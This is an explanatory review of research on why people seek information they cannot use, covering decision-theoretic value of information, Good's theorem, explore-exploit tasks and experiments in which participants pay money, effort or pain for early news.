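# Do People Want Information for Its Own Sake or for Its Use?

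## When is information useful, and when is it not?

Information seeking is behaviour whose purpose is to learn something, such as reading a forecast, ordering a medical test or trying an unfamiliar restaurant. It nearly always takes money, time or effort, and economists, psychologists and neuroscientists have all asked why people do it. Often the reason is obvious. A driver checks the traffic report, for example, to choose between the motorway and the back roads. The reason is less obvious in an example from *Neural circuitry of information seeking* (Bromberg-Martin and Monosov, 2020), which describes people who have voted and know they can no longer affect the result, but stay up late watching television when they meant to go to bed.

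The driver wants the report for its use, while the voter seems to want the result for its own sake, although she may have a use for it that an onlooker would miss. Telling these motives apart requires a way to calculate how useful a piece of information is.

### The value of a signal

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, offers one. The instrumental value of information is the expected improvement in outcomes from being able to choose after learning something instead of before. Take a signal s, meaning any observation that may change a person's beliefs, and the actions a open to that person:

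Value of information = Σ P(s) × max E[U(a) | s] − max E[U(a)]

U(a) is the utility of an action's outcome (how good it is for the person), and E is the probability-weighted average over what might happen. The first term is the expected utility of choosing the best action after seeing the signal, averaged over all possible signals. The second term is the expected utility of the best action chosen without a signal.

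Kobayashi and Hsu (2019), in *Common neural code for reward and information value*, built an experiment around this quantity. They offered people a lottery with one gain and one loss, such as +$9 and −$6, which they could accept or decline. The two outcomes started out equally likely, but people could pay to learn which of two lotteries they really faced, one where the gain was more likely or one where the loss was.

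Suppose that after the signal, the outcome it favours has a 5 in 6 chance, and count each dollar as one unit of utility. Without the signal, accepting is worth half of $9 minus half of $6, or $1.50, and declining is worth nothing, so she accepts. After good news, accepting is worth $6.50. After bad news, it is worth −$3.50, so she declines and gets nothing. Good and bad news are equally likely, so choosing after the signal is worth $3.25 on average, and the signal itself is worth $3.25 − $1.50 = $1.75. All of that value comes from the bad news, which half the time keeps her out of a bet that would lose her $3.50 on average.

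The experiment used three strengths of signal, and the same arithmetic covers each of them:

| Chance of the favoured outcome | Accepting after good news | Accepting after bad news | Choosing after the signal | Choosing before it | Value of the signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 3 | $4.00 | −$1.00 | $2.00 | $1.50 | $0.50 |
| 5 in 6 | $6.50 | −$3.50 | $3.25 | $1.50 | $1.75 |
| Certain | $9.00 | −$6.00 | $4.50 | $1.50 | $3.00 |

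At a price of $2, someone who cared only about the money would buy the perfect signal and neither of the others. Her willingness to pay for each signal, meaning the most money, effort or anything else she would give up for it, would match the last column.

If the loss is $1 instead of $6, with the same 5-in-6 signal, accepting the lottery is worth about $0.67 even after bad news, so she accepts whatever she learns. Her choice is worth $4.00 on average whether she makes it before or after the signal. The signal shifts her odds as much as it did in the first lottery, but it is worth nothing because it never changes what she does.

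Bennett, Bode and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic Valuation of Information in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, used a lottery that paid 20 cents or nothing with equal chances. Participants could not change the outcome, which they were told was already settled. While waiting for the result, each participant watched one of two sets of five cards turn over. In the informative set, mostly black cards meant a win and mostly red cards meant a loss. In the other set, the colours were unrelated to the result.

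Before the cards turn over, the lottery is worth 10 cents. It is worth 20 cents after good news and nothing after bad news, which averages to 10 cents. The value of the information is therefore 10 − 10 = 0, so the cards are of no use to the person even though they fully settle a question that started at even odds. This is true for any prize size. When a person has only one possible action, both "max" signs drop out of the formula, and the average of the updated expectations always equals the original expectation.

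Information like this is non-instrumental, meaning that it cannot improve any decision the recipient could make. Bennett and colleagues also charged for it, deducting the price only if the participant won. At a price of 3 cents, watching the informative cards lowers a participant's expected winnings from 10 cents to 8.5, so someone who cares only about money would be better off not buying the information.

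### Why free information never hurts a lone decision-maker

An expected-utility maximiser always picks the action with the highest probability-weighted average utility. For such a person, the value of a free signal can be zero, as with the cards, but never negative. The best-known proof is in a three-page 1967 note by the statistician I. J. Good, which *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) reconstructs. Good was answering a puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer. The probability that a horse will win, given a little evidence, is correct relative to that evidence, so Ayer asked why a gambler should prefer a probability based on more.

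Good's answer compares two ways of choosing. Let f(j, k) stand for the probability of getting result k from an observation, multiplied by the expected utility of act j given that result. Someone who acts without looking must settle on one act for all results, and the best she can get is the largest total that any one act gives. Someone who looks first can pick the best act separately for each result. So the proof comes down to one inequality:

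Σ max f(j, k) ≥ max Σ f(j, k)

Both sums run over results k, and both maxima run over acts j. The left side cannot be smaller, because a person who has looked can still choose the same act every time, as if she had not. In the $9 and $6 lottery with the 5-in-6 signal, accepting contributes $3.25 under good news and −$1.75 under bad news, while declining contributes zero either way. Looking first lets her accept only on good news, which raises her expected payoff from $1.50 to $3.25. The two sides are equal only when one act is best whatever the result, and then the observation makes no difference to her.

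Torsell finds the same reasoning well before Good, in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. It has since become the default view in economics. In *Information Avoidance*, Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein (2017) describe this view as holding that information is valuable only so far as it leads to better decisions, and that anyone can ignore useless information without being worse off.

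The result depends on three conditions. First, the observation must be free and take no time or attention. Second, the person must be deciding alone. Golman and colleagues note that ignorance can be an advantage when other people react to what someone knows. For example, a robber gains nothing by threatening a clerk who does not know the combination of the safe. Third, utility must depend only on outcomes. If a belief can itself be pleasant or painful to hold, a free medical result that changes no treatment can still make a patient better or worse off.

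Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that Good's theorem may be false even for a lone agent, and that looking before acting is rational only when it is a way to make one's act depend on the answer to a question. Where no act could depend on the answer, as with the cards, their principle gives no more reason to look than Good's does. On either account, a person with purely instrumental motives should be indifferent to the cards when they are free and unwilling to pay anything for them, but people do pay.

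### Exploring and exploiting

In both lotteries the information came from a separate source, either a signal for sale or a row of cards. But often the only way to learn about an option is to choose it. Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, give the example of a couple who can go to their favourite restaurant or try one they know nothing about. Going back to the favourite is exploitation, which means acting on what one already knows. Trying the new place is exploration, and the couple may miss a good dinner by doing it.

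The trade-off is easier to calculate with slot machines. Suppose machine A always pays 6 tokens per play. Machine B either always pays 10 or always pays nothing, and the player thinks the two equally likely. With one play left, she should choose A, since B is worth only 5 on average. With six plays left, staying with A brings 36 tokens, while starting with B brings 45 on average. Half the time B pays and she collects 60 tokens, and half the time she gets nothing on the first play, switches to A and collects 30.

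The value-of-information formula gives the same answer. Trying B first lowers her expected payment on that play by 1 token. The information raises the expected value of each of the five later plays from 6 tokens to 8, so it is worth 10 tokens, and exploring gives her a net gain of 9 tokens. If there were no later plays, the information would be worth nothing.

Wang and Wilson use a less tidy version of this problem, the Horizon Task. Two machines pay out variable amounts, and one has a higher average than the other. The experimenters dictate the first four plays of each game to control what the player knows. The player then makes either one free choice or six, and she can use what she learns from the first only if she has six. The experimenters look for two kinds of exploration in that first free choice.

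Directed exploration means choosing an option because more can be learned from it. To measure it, the experimenters have the player try one machine once and the other three times, then count how often she picks the machine she knows less well. Random exploration means choosing more variably, without aiming for the more informative option. To measure this, they have the player try each machine twice, so that both are equally informative, and count how often she picks the one that has paid less. A player who picks that machine sometimes discovers that she had underrated it, even if she wasn't trying to learn anything.

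### Noisy choice

Modelling random exploration takes a rule under which people usually, but not always, choose what they value more. The standard one is the softmax choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality. For two options A and B with values V(A) and V(B), the probability of choosing A is:

P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(-β(V(A) - V(B))))

The parameter β, called choice sensitivity, measures how strongly choices follow value. When β is zero, the person picks each option half the time, however much better one of them is. When β is very large, she almost always picks the better option. In between, she picks the better option more often when the gap in value is larger. If A is worth one token more than B, she picks A 73% of the time with a β of 1 per token, and more than 99% of the time with a β of 5. Under this rule, a person makes most of her mistakes when the options are close in value and the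 wrong choice loses her little.

Directed and random exploration change different parts of the rule. A directed explorer adds an information bonus to the estimated payout of the less familiar machine, because choosing it is informative, while a random explorer has a lower β. In a single situation, either change can produce the same behaviour. If the familiar machine is ahead by 2 tokens and β is 1, the player tries the other machine 12% of the time. A bonus of 2 tokens would raise that to 50%, and so would lowering β to zero. Telling the two apart takes more than one situation, because a bonus always favours the less familiar machine, while a lower β pulls choices towards an even split, whichever machine is ahead.

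A low β is also a poor guide to why someone's choices vary. Averbeck (2015), in *Theory of Choice in Bandit, Information Sampling and Foraging Tasks*, points out that the parameter only sets the amount of noise in choice, so it cannot distinguish exploration from plain noise, and bad learning looks like exploration. Some of the noise may not be random. If a diner avoids her usual restaurant whenever she sees a former partner go in, a researcher who does not know this will record her choices as erratic. Wang and Wilson tested for such hidden causes by giving people the same game twice, several minutes apart, without telling them it was a repeat. People contradicted themselves less often than they would have if they had chosen purely at random. At least 14% of the variability in random exploration came from consistent responses to what was on the screen. The remaining 86% is an upper limit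 on true randomness, since causes off the screen could account for some of it.

### An end, a means or an error

Suppose someone in Bennett and colleagues' lottery gives up 3 cents of a possible win to watch the informative cards. She may have a terminal preference for the information, meaning that she wants it as an end and would still want it if she were certain it led to nothing else. Or she may want it as a means, perhaps because she suspects, despite the instructions, that the cards hold a pattern that will help her win later rounds. Or her choice may have been an error, and she wanted neither the information nor anything it could bring her.

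Errors of this last kind do happen. Some of Bennett and colleagues' participants reported pressing the wrong key, because the keys for the two sets of cards swapped places from trial to trial, and the researchers gave these slips their own term in the model. Softmax noise produces more errors. If β is 1 and money is measured in cents, a participant who placed no value on the information would still choose it about 18% of the time at a price of 3 cents, so a few purchases are little evidence that she values it. But no value of β, and no rate of random slips, can make her choose the worse-paying option more than half the time. If she does that over many trials, she either values the information or believes something false about it.

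Acting on a false belief is different from making a slip. Someone who hunts for a pattern in the cards wants the information as a means, but is wrong about the facts. If she became convinced that no pattern exists, she should stop paying, whereas someone who wants the information for its own sake should continue. A purchase can also have more than one motive. Kobayashi and Hsu best predicted their participants' purchases with a model that combined the signal's usefulness with a further, non-instrumental motive.

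Researchers often call that further motive "intrinsic", which can describe either what a person wants now or where the want came from. A child who loves sugar wants sweetness for its own sake, with no thought of calories, even though the taste for it may well have evolved because sweet food was nourishing.

People could want information for its own sake because information is usually useful. Bromberg-Martin and Monosov suggest that animals can rarely calculate what a particular piece of information will be worth, so the brain shifts its estimate towards what similar information has usually been worth in nature. Bromberg-Martin, Merel and Monosov (2026), in *Why do we seek information about the future?*, develop this idea into a formal account of what they call "subjective value without instrumental value". If they are right, a voter watching television may want the election result tonight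 only for the sake of knowing it, even though she has that desire because knowing things tends to be useful.

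## Do people pay for information they cannot use?

Psychologists, economists and neuroscientists have offered people information they could not use in exchange for money, physical effort or pain. Each time, many people accepted. Their reasons are harder to establish, since some may have misread the instructions or hoped the information would help them in some other way.

### Paying with money

Bennett and colleagues ran their card lottery twice, each time with 40 staff and students of the University of Melbourne. In the first experiment, each person played 112 rounds with a possible win of 20 cents. The informative cards were free in a quarter of the rounds and cost 1, 3 or 5 cents in the rest. Participants had two seconds to pick a set of cards and then waited 18 seconds for the result. They saw the result whichever set they picked, so paying for the informative cards only let them learn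 it a few seconds early.

Participants picked the informative cards in 44% of rounds. This cost them 2.9% of their available winnings, or roughly 30 cents each in a session of about an hour. They picked the informative cards more than half the time when the cards were free, and less often as the price rose. The 44% average includes free rounds, but participants must have paid in at least about a quarter of the priced rounds, even if everyone picked the informative cards whenever they cost nothing.

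Because random errors could produce purchases at that rate, Bennett and colleagues compared a model in which people care only about money but choose noisily with one in which they also value information. The second model fitted far better, even when the researchers left out the free rounds. Caution about risk does not explain the purchases either, because buying never leaves a person with more money. At a price of 3 cents, a buyer ends up with 17 cents or nothing, and a non-buyer with 20 cents or nothing.

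In the second experiment, the cards turned over at different speeds, and the wait lasted 6, 18 or 30 seconds. Participants again picked the informative cards in about 43% of rounds. They picked them slightly more often when the cards turned over quickly, though speed mattered much less than price.

Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards*, put a similar choice to 565 people online. In each of 150 rounds, a participant chose between two lotteries, each shown as four stacks of 1-cent coins. The computer picked one stack at random from the chosen lottery and added it to her winnings. The colour of a lottery showed whether it was informative. After an informative one, she read a message such as "You won 7 coins!" After an uninformative one, a question mark replaced the number, and she never learned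 how much she had won in that round. The card players in Melbourne, by contrast, learned their result eventually whichever option they chose.

People chose informative lotteries over uninformative ones 69% of the time. Both kinds paid the same on average, so choosing at random would have given about 50%. People would have chosen each kind equally often if the informative lotteries had paid an estimated 1 cent less, so they were willing to pay 1 cent for the information, or 17% of the average lottery's expected payout of 6 cents.

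People paid more for information when the possible payouts were more spread out, even when entropy, a measure of uncertainty that depends only on probabilities, was lower. In some lotteries, two stacks held four coins more than the average and two held four fewer. In others, one stack held four more, one held four fewer, and two held the average. Payouts in the first kind of lottery are more spread out, with a standard deviation of 4 coins against 2.8, but entropy is lower (1 bit against 1.5) because there are two possible results instead of three.

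In a separate experiment, 210 other people chose between learning the result immediately and learning it about 12 seconds later. On average they preferred to learn it immediately, but only 21% of individuals showed a preference distinguishable from chance.

### Paying with effort and pain

A few cents may matter too little to people to count as a price. Goh, Bennett and colleagues (2021) used physical effort instead of money in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information*. They argue that even a small charge puts many buyers off at once, while rising effort puts them off gradually, which makes it easier to see how much each person wants the information.

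In their study, 26 young adults played a lottery with nine cards, each red or black, and won 10 cents if most of the cards were in the winning colour. After seeing some of the cards, a participant could squeeze a handle to turn over the rest, or squeeze it lightly and wait for the result. The researchers set six levels of required force, each a fraction of the participant's strongest grip. To check that participants disliked the effort, the researchers also offered them money to squeeze, and participants turned down more offers as the force went up.

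As the force went up, demand for information fell in the same way. Demand was highest when the visible cards left the odds near even, and lowest when they made the result almost certain. Participants also sought information more when they were likely to win than when they were likely to lose. A 20% chance of winning is as uncertain as an 80% chance, so a wish to end uncertainty cannot by itself explain that difference.

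In *When knowledge hurts*, Bode, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would accept painful heat in exchange for information. They strapped a heating device to the forearms of 40 people and found the temperatures that each person rated as low, moderate and high pain, which averaged 38, 42 and 46°C. In each round, a computer flipped a coin whose two sides were worth different numbers of points. Participants could accept the heat to learn which side was worth which amount. If they refused, they still received their winnings but never found out how many points that flip had won them. They waited just as long either way, so they could not finish sooner by refusing.

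Participants accepted high pain in nearly half of the rounds, and lower levels of pain more often. They were more willing to accept pain when the average prize was larger and when the two possible prizes were further apart. The whole game paid at most 10 Australian dollars for 96 flips, or about 10 cents a flip.

The high pain lasted two seconds at full heat and stayed below participants' maximum tolerance. Participants had also volunteered for a study involving pain, so people in general might refuse more often. Still, few people would ignore a burning sensation on the arm the way they might ignore 3 cents, so the money results are hard to explain as carelessness about small sums.

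### Did participants misunderstand?

All of these results depend on participants believing that the information was useless. Some may have suspected that informative lotteries paid better, or that the cards held a pattern. If Bennett and colleagues' participants had bought the cards to look for a pattern, they should have bought fewer as none emerged. But their purchases did not change significantly over the seven blocks of the session.

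Bromberg-Martin and colleagues directly tested whether participants understood what the two colours meant. They warned participants that the colours would swap meanings at some point, and swapped them about halfway through. Several times during the game, they showed participants a pair of lotteries and asked them to pick out either the informative or the uninformative one, paying 10 cents for a correct answer. Most people got most of these questions right, and the results were similar when the researchers excluded those who did badly. After the game, participants chose from a list what the colours had meant. The wrong answers included the number of coins a lottery paid and the chance of winning. The people who answered correctly still valued information more when the lottery's result was more uncertain.

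These checks are good evidence that participants did not mistake the informative colour for a sign of higher pay, but weaker evidence that they thought the information useless. A participant could know exactly what the colours meant and still feel that tracking her results might help her choose better later, and none of the answer options would have revealed this.

The researchers ran a version of the task with four monkeys, who worked for juice and had no written instructions to misunderstand. The monkeys had many sessions to learn that information never got them more juice. All four still valued information more when the amount of juice was uncertain, and one gave up about 16% of the average offer to learn the amount early. Whichever offer they chose, the monkeys saw how much juice was coming half a second before it arrived, so they did not need the earlier information to get ready to drink.

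A more awkward result is that participants paid for the message at the end even when all four stacks in a lottery were the same height, so they already knew what they would win. They gave up 0.72 cents on average, compared with 1.06 cents when the result was uncertain, and people who understood the colours paid too. Bromberg-Martin and colleagues suggest that participants may have wanted confirmation that the money would reach their accounts, or just an extra picture on the screen.

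If the same motives applied in the uncertain lotteries, people paid only about 0.34 of the 1.06 cents to learn something. The price of 1 cent therefore probably overstates how much they valued information, perhaps by a factor of three. The card lottery does not have this problem, because everyone saw the final result on the screen whichever cards they had watched. Goh and colleagues' lottery does not have it either, but the pain experiment does, because anyone who refused the heat got no confirmation of her winnings.

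Participants might also have chosen the informative cards because the other set was boring to watch. Bennett and colleagues tried to keep participants equally attentive to both sets. In about a tenth of rounds, one card in either set showed a white X, and a participant who failed to press a key within 1.5 seconds lost a dollar. Participants pressed the key in time for about 97% of the Xs, and did equally well with both sets. They were evidently watching the uninformative cards, although they may have enjoyed the informative ones more.

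### Did they want confidence in a decision?

Eliaz and Schotter (2010), in *Paying for confidence*, argue that people pay for information to feel surer of a decision they are about to make, even when the information would not change it. They asked students at New York University to guess which of two boxes, A or B, held $20. A computer had picked one of two urns at random, then drawn a ball marked A or B from it to decide which box held the money. The students could pay to learn which urn the computer had picked.

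In one version, one urn held only balls marked A, and the other held 60% A balls, so box A was the better guess for either urn. A student who does not know the urn wins with box A 80% of the time, which makes her guess worth $16. If she learns the urn, her chance of winning becomes either 100% or 60%, but the average is still 80% and her guess is still worth $16, so the formula for the value of information gives knowing the urn a value of zero.

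Eliaz and Schotter offered this information to three groups of 21 to 23 students. One group could buy it before choosing a box. Another group first had to say which box they would choose if they learned that it was one urn or the other, and could then buy. The last group could buy only after choosing. The table gives the share of each group that agreed to pay:

| Price | Before choosing a box | Before choosing, after thinking it through | After choosing a box |
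|---|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 78% | 52% | 5% |
| $2.00 | 43% | 29% | 0% |
| $4.00 | 35% | 19% | 0% |

The researchers made students think it through because people may not realise that information is useless until they work out what they would do with it. They cite an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir, in which most students gave up a discount on a holiday so that they could wait for an exam result before deciding. Once they knew their results, most said they would have gone whether they had passed or failed.

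Some of the buyers in New York may have made the same mistake, since fewer students bought after thinking it through. But every student who paid 50 cents after thinking it through had just said that she would choose box A in either case. Across 14 combinations of urns and prices, only one difference between the two groups was statistically significant. The groups were so small, though, that a real drop could easily have failed to reach significance.

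Almost nobody paid after choosing a box. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that the students did not want information for its own sake, because they knew no more about the urn after choosing than before. The result also counts against the idea that people buy information only because an experimenter's offer suggests it is useful, since the offer would have suggested the same thing after the choice. The students' own explanations fit the researchers' account. One wrote, "I paid the fee to give me confidence in my decision."

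However, students who had already chosen had very little to gain from the information, because they were about to find out whether they had won. Learning the urn would only have updated their odds a moment before that. The card players, by contrast, waited 18 seconds. When Eliaz and Schotter added a delay between the choice and the outcome in a small follow-up, more people paid, but the increase was not statistically significant. Their experiment is therefore a poor test of whether people want news while they wait.

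Bennett and colleagues reply that confidence cannot explain their own results, because their participants had no decision to feel confident about. The card players did not choose the lottery or guess its outcome, and neither did the people who squeezed handles or accepted heat. Confidence may well explain why the students in New York paid for information, but people also give something up for information when they have no decision to make.

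Eliaz and Schotter also ran a version with three urns, in which 32 students could buy the answer to one question. In every situation, at least as many students asked whether the computer had picked the worst urn for box A as asked whether it had picked the best. Goh and colleagues' participants, by contrast, wanted news most when it was likely to be good. People may want to rule out the worst case when they are about to commit to a choice, but may prefer to hear about a likely win when they can only wait.

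### Learning the price by experience

In all of these experiments, participants could see how much they would have to give up for the information. Pigeons and starlings also give up food for advance information, but they have to learn how much by trying the options, as people often do in everyday life. Earlier studies that tested people this way had fewer than 20 participants each and were inconclusive.

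*The effect of noninstrumental information on reward learning* (Embrey, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports larger experiments. In each of 60 rounds, participants chose between options named Find Out Now and Keep It Secret, then waited 20 seconds for the result. Find Out Now immediately showed a happy face for a win or a sad face for no win, while Keep It Secret showed a confused face. The researchers told participants that both options won half the time, but not that a win was worth about 80 points under Find Out Now and 120 under Keep It Secret. Choosing Find Out Now therefore reduced expected winnings by a third, which participants could learn only from the points they received. A control group chose between a square and a triangle with the same payoffs, and neither shape revealed the result early.

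In the first experiment, with 99 people, the odds of choosing the worse-paying option were 1.76 times as high when it came with early news, though this estimate is imprecise (95% confidence interval 1.03 to 2.98). In the second, with 253 people across several sets of payoffs, the odds were 1.46 times as high. Someone who would otherwise choose the worse-paying option 30% of the time would choose it about 43% of the time with the first increase and 38% with the second. When both options paid the same, early news raised the odds by a factor of 1.32, which was barely significant. When the option with early news paid more, the news made no detectable difference.

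People chose the lower-paying option less often as the game went on. The control group, who never got any news, showed much the same decline, so both groups were probably learning which option paid less. The gap between the groups did not shrink detectably, so there is no clear sign that curiosity faded.

Embrey and colleagues also asked whether the pleasure of early news made people overestimate how many points Find Out Now gave. If it did, participants would have given up points without realising it. When asked to estimate the average win from each option, participants gave noisy answers but did not consistently overrate Find Out Now, so at least some of them seem to have knowingly accepted fewer points. The control group's options were plain shapes, so the study does not rule out that some people may have chosen Find Out Now because of its name or its happy faces.

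### How much do people give up?

The sizes of these effects are hard to compare. The 1 cent that Bromberg-Martin and colleagues report is the price at which people would choose the two kinds of lottery equally often. The 2.9% of winnings in the card lottery is what people lost on average, including the many rounds in which they bought nothing. Neither Goh and colleagues nor Bode and colleagues asked participants to trade effort or pain for money in the same choice as information, so their results can't be converted into a price.

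The prices are easier to compare as shares of expected winnings. Bennett and colleagues charged 5%, 15% or 25%, after adjusting for the fact that only winners paid. In the version of the box game with a sure urn and a 60% urn, the fees were about 3%, 12.5% and 25% of the expected $16. Roughly a third of students paid the highest fee when they could buy before choosing. In Embrey and colleagues' study, the price was 33%.

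Some people accept steep prices in relative terms, but nearly all the sums were tiny in absolute terms. The prizes were 20 cents in the card lottery, 10 cents in the effort experiment and about 6 cents in the online one. The only sizable real prize was the $20 in the box game, where only one of the 15 situations each student considered counted for payment.

Bode, Jiwa and colleagues (2023), in *Non-instrumental information seeking is resistant to acute stress*, used an auction to measure how much people would pay for information they could not use. In each of 75 rounds, 67 people bid between 0 and 5 cents to learn what a coin flip had won them. The computer set a hidden price, and participants who bid at least that much paid the hidden price and got the information. Their bid determined whether they bought the information but not how much they paid, so it was best to bid exactly what the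 information was worth to them. People generally bid more than zero, and they bid more when the average prize was larger or the two prizes were further apart. Both patterns also appeared in the pain experiment.

To study larger stakes, researchers have mostly had to ask people to imagine them. Bari and Gershman (2025), in *The Value of Non-Instrumental Information in Anxiety*, registered their analysis in advance and asked 227 people online to imagine spending an hour in a locked room, after which they might win or lose $1,000. Hearing the outcome at the start of the hour would cost nothing, $5 or $100. People generally wanted to know, but the price had by far the largest effect on their answers. Nobody paid or won real money, so people may choose differently when they can.

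Large stakes also make it harder to be sure that information is useless. Someone who may win $1,000 in an hour can spend the hour deciding what to do with it. Bari and Gershman adapt a model by Pierson and Goodman in which this is why people want the news. Suppose the event has probability p, and planning for it takes effort that a person values at C. If she plans without knowing, she wastes that effort whenever the event fails to happen. Learning the outcome first saves her, on average:

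(1 − p) × C

Suppose a person would plan for an event without knowing whether it will happen, but would pay $20 to avoid the effort. If the odds are even, news of whether it will happen is worth $10 to her, because half the time it spares her the planning. The news can also help someone who would not otherwise have planned, because it lets her plan only when there is something to plan for. Participants wanted the news more when the event was more likely, even though uncertainty is greatest at even odds. This fits a desire to plan more closely than it fits a desire to end uncertainty.

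On this account the information is instrumental because it improves her decision about how to spend the hour, even though it cannot change whether she wins. The planning model applies much less to a 20-cent lottery that ends in 18 seconds, because there is almost nothing to plan. Tiny prizes are therefore a cleaner test of whether people pay for useless information, but they do not show how much people would pay when the outcome matters to them.

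### Differences between people

People differed widely in how often they chose information. In Bennett and colleagues' first experiment, people chose the informative cards in an average of 44% of rounds, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points across people. In the second, the standard deviation was 25 points. The model without a value for information fit 3 of the 40 people in the first experiment better than the model with one. Online, 69% of individuals showed a statistically significant preference for informative lotteries, while the rest showed no clear preference or disliked the information.

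Eliaz and Schotter saw a sharper split when they gave 24 students the same choice 20 times at a price of 50 cents. Half of the students never bought the information. The other half bought it 158 times in total and showed little sign of losing interest, with 40 purchases in the first five rounds and 34 in the last five. Overall, students bought the information in about a third of choices, but that average describes few of them well.

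Anxiety may explain some of the differences, though the evidence is mixed. Bari and Gershman found that people who reported more bodily symptoms of anxiety, such as a hot face, were more willing to pay for news, while people who reported more negative moods were less willing. In the pain experiment, anxious people accepted low pain more often, but not moderate or high pain. That experiment had 40 participants, which is too few to say much about personality.

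Brief stress seems to make little difference to how much people will pay for information. Before the auction, Bode and colleagues had half of their participants hold a hand in ice water for three minutes while an experimenter watched and a camera pointed at their faces. Their cortisol, a stress hormone, rose, but they bid about as much for information as people who had held a hand in warm water.

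## What could people gain from such information?

People who pay for news they cannot use must get something from it besides a better decision. They may prefer to learn things early, dislike uncertainty while they wait, enjoy looking forward to a prize, or keep thinking about a question that has caught their attention. Economists and psychologists have turned each of these ideas into a formula, and the formulas differ on when people should want news and when they should avoid it.

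### A preference for knowing early

Under ordinary expected utility, it makes no difference when a person learns a result that she cannot act on. In 1978, the economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus published a model in which the timing can matter. A person first works out the expected utility of what lies ahead, given what she knows today. She then uses a function W to convert that figure into its value to her today. If she receives a signal s today, her prospects are worth:

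Value today = Σ P(s) × W(E[U | s])

If she receives no signal, they are worth W(E[U]).

Whether she wants the signal depends on the shape of W. Suppose a lottery pays 20 cents or nothing with equal chances, each cent is one unit of utility, and W(x) = x²/20. If she learns the result today, the lottery is worth 20 to her half the time and nothing the other half, or 10 on average. If she has to wait, it is worth W(10) = 5, so she would pay for early news. She is indifferent if W is a straight line, and would rather find out later if W flattens out as x grows.

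Bennett and colleagues point out that the model doesn't explain what in a person's mind gives W its shape. Impatience, worry and curiosity could each make W curve upwards.

### A dislike of remaining uncertain

Bennett and colleagues proposed uncertainty aversion, meaning here a dislike of remaining uncertain while waiting for an outcome. They measured uncertainty by entropy. For a lottery with a chance p of winning, entropy in bits is:

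H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 bit at even odds, about 0.47 bits when the chance of winning is 90%, and zero when the result is certain.

In the uncertainty-penalty model, each time a card turns over, the participant multiplies the value of her new situation by e^(−kH), where H measures her uncertainty and k measures how much she dislikes it. If k is zero, she cares only about money. If k is 0.1, each card that leaves a lottery at even odds reduces its value by about 10%, so five uninformative cards reduce a 10-cent lottery to about 6 cents. Informative cards move her towards certainty, so she loses less.

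This model fitted 37 of the 40 participants in the first experiment better than a purely instrumental one, even after a penalty for its extra parameter. But information had no value in the instrumental model, so any model that made the informative cards more attractive might have fitted better. The comparison therefore does not establish that people wanted relief from uncertainty.

The formula also makes an odd prediction about losses, which Bennett and colleagues' lottery did not include. Multiplying by a number below one shrinks losses as well as gains, so an uncertain loss of 10 cents would feel like a loss of about 9 cents. A person facing only losses would therefore prefer to stay uncertain, even though the formula is meant to describe a dislike of uncertainty. Extending the idea to losses requires subtracting a penalty from a situation's value instead of multiplying the value by a number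 below one.

### Early and late news remove the same uncertainty

People might also enjoy gaining information, whether or not they dislike uncertainty. Bennett and colleagues suggest that behaviour alone may not distinguish these motives, because their penalty for uncertainty can be rewritten as a bonus for each bit of uncertainty a person removes. But the two can lead to different choices when people will eventually learn the result anyway.

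Suppose a coin flip decides a lottery, and a person can learn the result now or in 18 seconds. She starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Let r be the pleasure she gets from each bit of information gain (reduction in uncertainty), and let c be the discomfort of spending one second with 1 bit of uncertainty.

| | Result now | Result in 18 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Bits removed at the start | 1 | 0 |
| Bits removed at the end | 0 | 1 |
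| Total reward for information gain | r | r |
| Seconds spent with 1 bit of uncertainty | 0 | 18 |
| Total penalty for uncertainty | 0 | 18c |

If she only enjoys information gain, and does not mind when the enjoyment comes, she is indifferent between early and late news and should pay nothing to get it early. The same is true if the news arrives in pieces, because the pieces still add up to 1 bit on average. If she dislikes each second of uncertainty, she should pay up to 18c for early news, or 1.8 cents if c is 0.1 cents. In Melbourne, only winners paid for the informative cards, so the cards cost 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 cents on average. She would buy them at the two lower prices and refuse them at the highest.

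A reward for information can still make her prefer early news if she discounts later rewards. If each second of delay takes 1% off the reward, early news is worth r and late news is worth 0.83r. Alternatively, the reward itself could be larger when the news arrives earlier. If removing a bit of uncertainty earns her c for every second left in the wait, she makes the same choices as someone who gets the penalty. But then she values the time she spends knowing the result, not just the information gained.

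None of this applies when people who don't get early news never find out the outcome. In Bromberg-Martin and colleagues' online lotteries, for example, people who chose an uninformative lottery never learned what it had paid, so a simple reward for information gain would be enough to make them pay for an informative one.

A penalty for each second of uncertainty does not fit all of Bennett and colleagues' data either. In their second experiment, slower cards came with a longer wait, so the informative cards saved people more seconds of uncertainty. Such a penalty predicts that people would choose these cards more often when the cards were slow, but they chose them slightly less often. The researchers' model counts cards instead of seconds, so it predicts no difference. They suggest that people may discount information that comes later, although adding discounting did not improve the model's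 fit for most participants.

### Savouring and dread

Anticipatory utility is pleasure or distress that a person feels now about an outcome still to come. Dawson and Johnson (2026), in *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, give a formula for it that builds on work by the economists George Loewenstein, Andrew Caplin and John Leahy. In a simplified form, without discounting:

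U = Σ pᵢ v(xᵢ) + ∫₀ᵀ Σ pᵢ μ(xᵢ, t) dt

The first term is the expected value of the outcomes themselves. The second adds up what the person feels over a wait of length T, where μ(x, t) is the pleasure or distress of imagining outcome x at time t.

People seem to value anticipation. Dawson and Johnson describe a study by Loewenstein in which people would pay more for a kiss from a film star in three days than in one day, apparently so that they could look forward to it. They would also pay more to avoid an electric shock due in a year than one due in three days, which would spare them a year of dread. In UK survey data, Dawson and Johnson found that the displeasure of anticipating losses outweighs the pleasure of anticipating equal gains.

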